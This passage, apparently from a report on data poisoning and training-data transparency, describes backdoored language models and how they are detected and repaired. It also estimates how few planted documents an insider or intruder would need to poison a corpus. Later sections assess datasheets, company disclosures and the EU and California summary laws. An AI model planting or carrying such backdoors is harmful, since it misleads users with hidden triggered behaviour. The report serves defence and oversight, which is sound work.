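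That reliance on memory can fail when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase. In the paper's test of the sampling step on such a model, the trigger was an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model wrote unprompted related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. More samples might have helped, but a theme has no exact wording to memorise.

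*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which uses emotional tone as a backdoor trigger, observes that most detectors rely on finding a local oddity in the text, a large change in the output or a trigger they can reconstruct. A detector's success rate therefore depends heavily on which backdoors its testers chose. The tests can also be easier than real use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes one test in which about half of the models had backdoors, and for some of those the testers had poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning examples. Even so, the older scanners scored zero on almost every model when they had to match the planted text exactly, so the testers accepted approximate matches.

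Another option is to repair the model without finding the trigger. Kim and Lee plant four harmless backdoors of their own during fine-tuning, hoping that the model will store them together with the attacker's. They then train the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear, using 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. In tests on models with seven and eight billion parameters, the attacker's trigger produced toxic replies to between 49% and 96% of 218 test instructions before the repair, and to at most 0.9% after it. Further training on the same 128 examples without the planted backdoors left the rate between 31% and 95% for three of the four kinds of trigger.

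After the repair, one of the models, Qwen3 8B, followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions, compared with 90% for a version that was never poisoned. The repair and the attack each caused part of this drop. Kim and Lee poisoned a fifth of the fine-tuning data, and it is unknown whether a defender's backdoors would merge with one planted by a few hundred documents during pretraining.

### Tracing a behaviour and limiting the damage

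Once someone has noticed a bad answer, developers can try to find the documents responsible. They can search the corpus for passages that match the answer, or estimate each document's influence by comparing how it changed the model's parameters during training with the change that would make the bad answer more likely. Both methods need an example of the behaviour, so neither can discover a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Influence is also hard to measure when 250 documents contribute to the same behaviour, because removing any one would change almost nothing.

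Crawl records can help identify poisoned documents that text matching misses. Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, so finding one doesn't help to find the others. Zhang and colleagues relied on the recorded address and time of each download. The page they found in FineWeb had the same download time, to the second, as a page in Common Crawl's archive, which showed that both came from the same visit. With such records, a developer who finds one poisoned page can remove everything else from that site. Repairing a poisoned model is a separate job, and Tian and Rizoiu found that models retrained on true statements still made some of the decisions caused by the poisoning.

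Operators can also restrict what an agent may do, regardless of what it learned in training. Hu and colleagues planted an attack that ran an outsider's program on the user's computer. An agent that cannot install programs or contact unknown addresses could not complete that attack. The operator needs to know which actions are dangerous, but does not need to know the trigger. These limits are weaker when a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, looks like a permitted one, and they do not stop a model from giving false medical advice.

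### What a fully trusted corpus would leave

Limiting a corpus to text from known, reliable publishers would exclude comment spam, expired domains and anonymous websites. The remaining attackers would be people with legitimate or stolen access. The defences that Carlini and colleagues propose assume that everyone who maintains and distributes a dataset is honest.

One insider could write enough documents to poison a corpus. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged about 1,260 words, so a staff writer who published one article of that length each working day would produce as many in a year. Those articles would make up less than one millionth of the filtered Common Pile, but that corpus is less than twice the size of the largest one on which the attack worked. An intruder in a publisher's computer system could work faster by altering old articles that no editor will read again. Hashes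 would expose the changes only if someone had recorded the hashes before the break-in. The NSA recommends signed records partly so that no single person can alter the data unnoticed.

These attacks are harder than posting comments. Editors read new articles, the writer risks their reputation and job, and a developer who discovers the scheme can remove everything that person wrote. A trusted corpus therefore has far fewer possible attackers and is much easier to clean after an attack.

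It gives no protection to post-training, where contractors and hired experts write much of the data and an attack may need far fewer poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, 50 to 90 examples were enough, which one person could write in a few days. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) simulated two dishonest contributors to a set of counselling conversations, one playing the client and the other the counsellor. The filters they tested kept nearly all of the poisoned conversations.

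## Recording what went in so that outsiders can check it

Good records help a developer clean up its corpus after an attack, but outsiders can check its claims about the corpus only if it publishes enough of those records.

### What a useful record contains

The usual model for such a record is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with written answers to seven groups of questions, covering its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. They advise dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans, and to answer each group at the relevant stage.

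Their worked examples were a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews. For a web corpus, a useful record also needs numbers:

- every source, with the date of each crawl and its share of the tokens
- every filter, with its threshold and its code or training examples
- the documents and tokens left after each step
- known gaps, such as websites that block crawlers and languages that a filter removed

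Without those numbers, a statement that a developer "filtered for quality" could mean that it removed 1% of the text or 99%.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined datasets on public repositories and found that their makers often gave no information about how they collected or processed the data. These were the worst-documented topics, while purpose and uses were the best documented.

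*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already cover much of what matters for security and need only a few more questions. That may be enough to document things like who has access to a dataset. But a datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, and tracing poisoned data requires a record of each document's web address, download time and, ideally, who could edit the page.

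### What developers publish

Dolma 3, the data used to train Olmo 3, has the most complete public record of any large corpus. Developers of other downloadable models usually publish less. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the size of the pretraining corpus, 23.8 trillion tokens, and has sections on web curation and deduplication.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their training data in a few sentences of the system card or model card published with each new model. The 2025 card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists public web pages up to March 2025, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed, and text generated at Anthropic. In the card, Anthropic also says that its crawler follows robots.txt and avoids pages that require a login. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0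 transparency* (2025), the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 were also very brief about training data.

EU law now requires a separate public summary of training data. The table compares what an outsider can learn from Dolma 3 and from a typical summary by a large company.

| Question | Dolma 3 | Typical EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Is a particular page in the corpus? | Anyone can search for it | Only the developer can tell |
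| Which Common Crawl snapshots did the developer use? | Listed | Usually not stated |
| How much did each filter remove? | Counts for each step | Not stated |
| How large is the corpus? | Exact count | One of three broad ranges |
| Does it contain a known poisoned document? | Anyone can search for it | Only the developer can tell |

Outsiders can't fully check whether an open corpus is trustworthy. A researcher can find a newspaper article in Dolma 3 and read it for errors, but can't tell from the web address alone whether a stranger added the last paragraph as a comment. Researchers also can't find a backdoor by searching the corpus if they don't know what to search for.

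### Whether companies are becoming more open

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the latest edition, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 37 of 2023 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The fall probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. More than half of the questions were new, and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three disclosed relatively little. Still, only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Among companies scored in both years, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Anthropic's fell by five and Google's by six.

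Training data was one of the weakest areas. Companies averaged 15% on five questions about the data's size, languages and subjects, outsiders' access to it, and whether someone else could reproduce it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored zero on these. On 12 questions about how companies acquire data, Google earned four points, Anthropic three and OpenAI one.

IBM earned every point on data, so a commercial developer can disclose this information. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences between companies come largely from the companies' own choices, although they note that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. A company that names its sources may give plaintiffs evidence against it.

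### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

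The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form for developers to fill in, covering both pretraining and post-training data. The form is mainly meant to help people exercise their legal rights, especially copyright, so it is a poor guide to whether a corpus is trustworthy.

Developers give the amount of text as one of three ranges: less than a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. GPT-3 and Olmo 3 would both fall in the middle range, although Olmo 3 trained on about 20 times as much text.

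Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that they used. A developer that used ten trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. That is about 700,000 times the amount of poisoned text that was enough, in experiments, to plant a backdoor that made models output gibberish.

Large companies that crawl web pages themselves must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. But Common Crawl snapshots count as a public dataset, so a developer who relies on them can name the archive without listing any websites. For licensed data, developers need only state that they have licences and whether the data is text, images or something else.

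The form has no question about poisoning and little about filtering. Developers who use part of a large public dataset describe their general approach to choosing that part, and all developers describe in general terms how they remove illegal content. To protect trade secrets, the Commission excludes from the second description any selection meant to improve a model's abilities. The form has no field for thresholds or amounts removed.

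In one field, developers who train on machine-written text must name the models that wrote it, if those models are on the market, and describe any others. This would help an outsider judge whether a model might have inherited hidden traits from a closely related model, a risk that content filters miss.

The AI Office can see more than the public summary. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request technical documentation and run its own evaluations. Under Annex XI of the Act, that documentation has to cover where the data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it, but developers don't have to publish the documentation.

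### How developers have complied

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. They graded each document on 242 points, covering how clear and complete it was and how useful it would be to someone trying to exercise their rights. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, scored highest.

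The number has grown quickly since. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), now has 80, along with 46 models that it believes should have a summary but for which it found none. These are some of the grades, from A+ to F:

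| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

A developer can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the researchers also count optional fields. Outsiders may also be unable to check the data behind a high grade. Bria AI trains its image generator only on licensed data, for which the form requires little information, so it can score well while revealing little about what the model learned from. A developer using only trusted sources could do the same.

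In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. Some wording was too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

The lab cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reports that the office was expected to begin with safety and security, so summaries may not be its first concern. So far the law has been more effective at getting companies to publish summaries than at making them informative.

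### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their datasets covering twelve topics. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), these include the sources, the collection dates and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why, but they don't have to say how much they removed, and poisoning is not one of the twelve topics.

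xAI sued to block the law. It argues that the law violates its constitutional rights, including free speech, and that information about its datasets is a trade secret. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) explains, the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) said that it expected the appeals court's opinion later in the year.

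*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules like these to nutrition labels for food. It argues that the rules often miss their aims because policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. This criticism applies to how both laws handle poisoning, because a developer could answer every question truthfully without having looked for planted documents.

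### Whether openness helps attackers

An attacker who can download a developer's filters can test a document against them before posting it. In the tests so far, this has helped attackers little, because ordinary filters barely distinguish planted text from clean text. Keeping such filters secret would therefore protect little, and researchers could find this weakness because the filters were published.

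Secrecy makes more sense for a filter built to detect poison, because an attacker who had a copy could keep changing a document until it passed. A developer could keep that filter private and have an independent auditor measure how much planted text it catches. Some other defences, such as copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, work even when attackers know about them.

Publishing a list of every document that a weapons filter removed would help people find the dangerous knowledge it was meant to exclude, so it would be safer to publish only the filter's error rates and the amount removed. Companies could disclose much more about sources, dates and ordinary filters without helping attackers to a comparable degree. Their stronger reasons for withholding this information are probably commercial and legal.

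### What to ask about each step

The table lists measurements that an outsider could request from a developer. The warning signs come from the experiments and audits of the past few years, and no standards body has adopted them.

| Step | Measurement to ask for | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Tokens from each source, with crawl dates | The developer names only "public web data" |
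| Rule-based filters | Tokens each rule removes, and test scores with and without it | A rule removes a tenth of the text for no clear gain |
| Deduplication | Scores of models trained on the kept text and on the removed text | The removed text gives the better model |
| Quality filter | Training examples, threshold, and scores on varied tests | Scores rise only on exam questions |
| Toxicity filter | Removal rates by dialect and subject, with a sample checked by hand | One group loses text at several times the average rate |
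| Illegal images | Matches with known abuse images, and results from a classifier for new ones | The developer ran only one of these checks, or neither |
| Dangerous knowledge | Test scores before and after filtering, and the cost of restoring the knowledge | A few hundred steps of fine-tuning restore it |
| Repetition | Number of passes over each source | Many passes over a source that anyone can edit |
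| Poisoning defences | Share of planted test documents caught, for each type of attack | Planted and clean documents pass at similar rates |
| Record-keeping | A trial removal of every document from one website | The developer cannot find them all |
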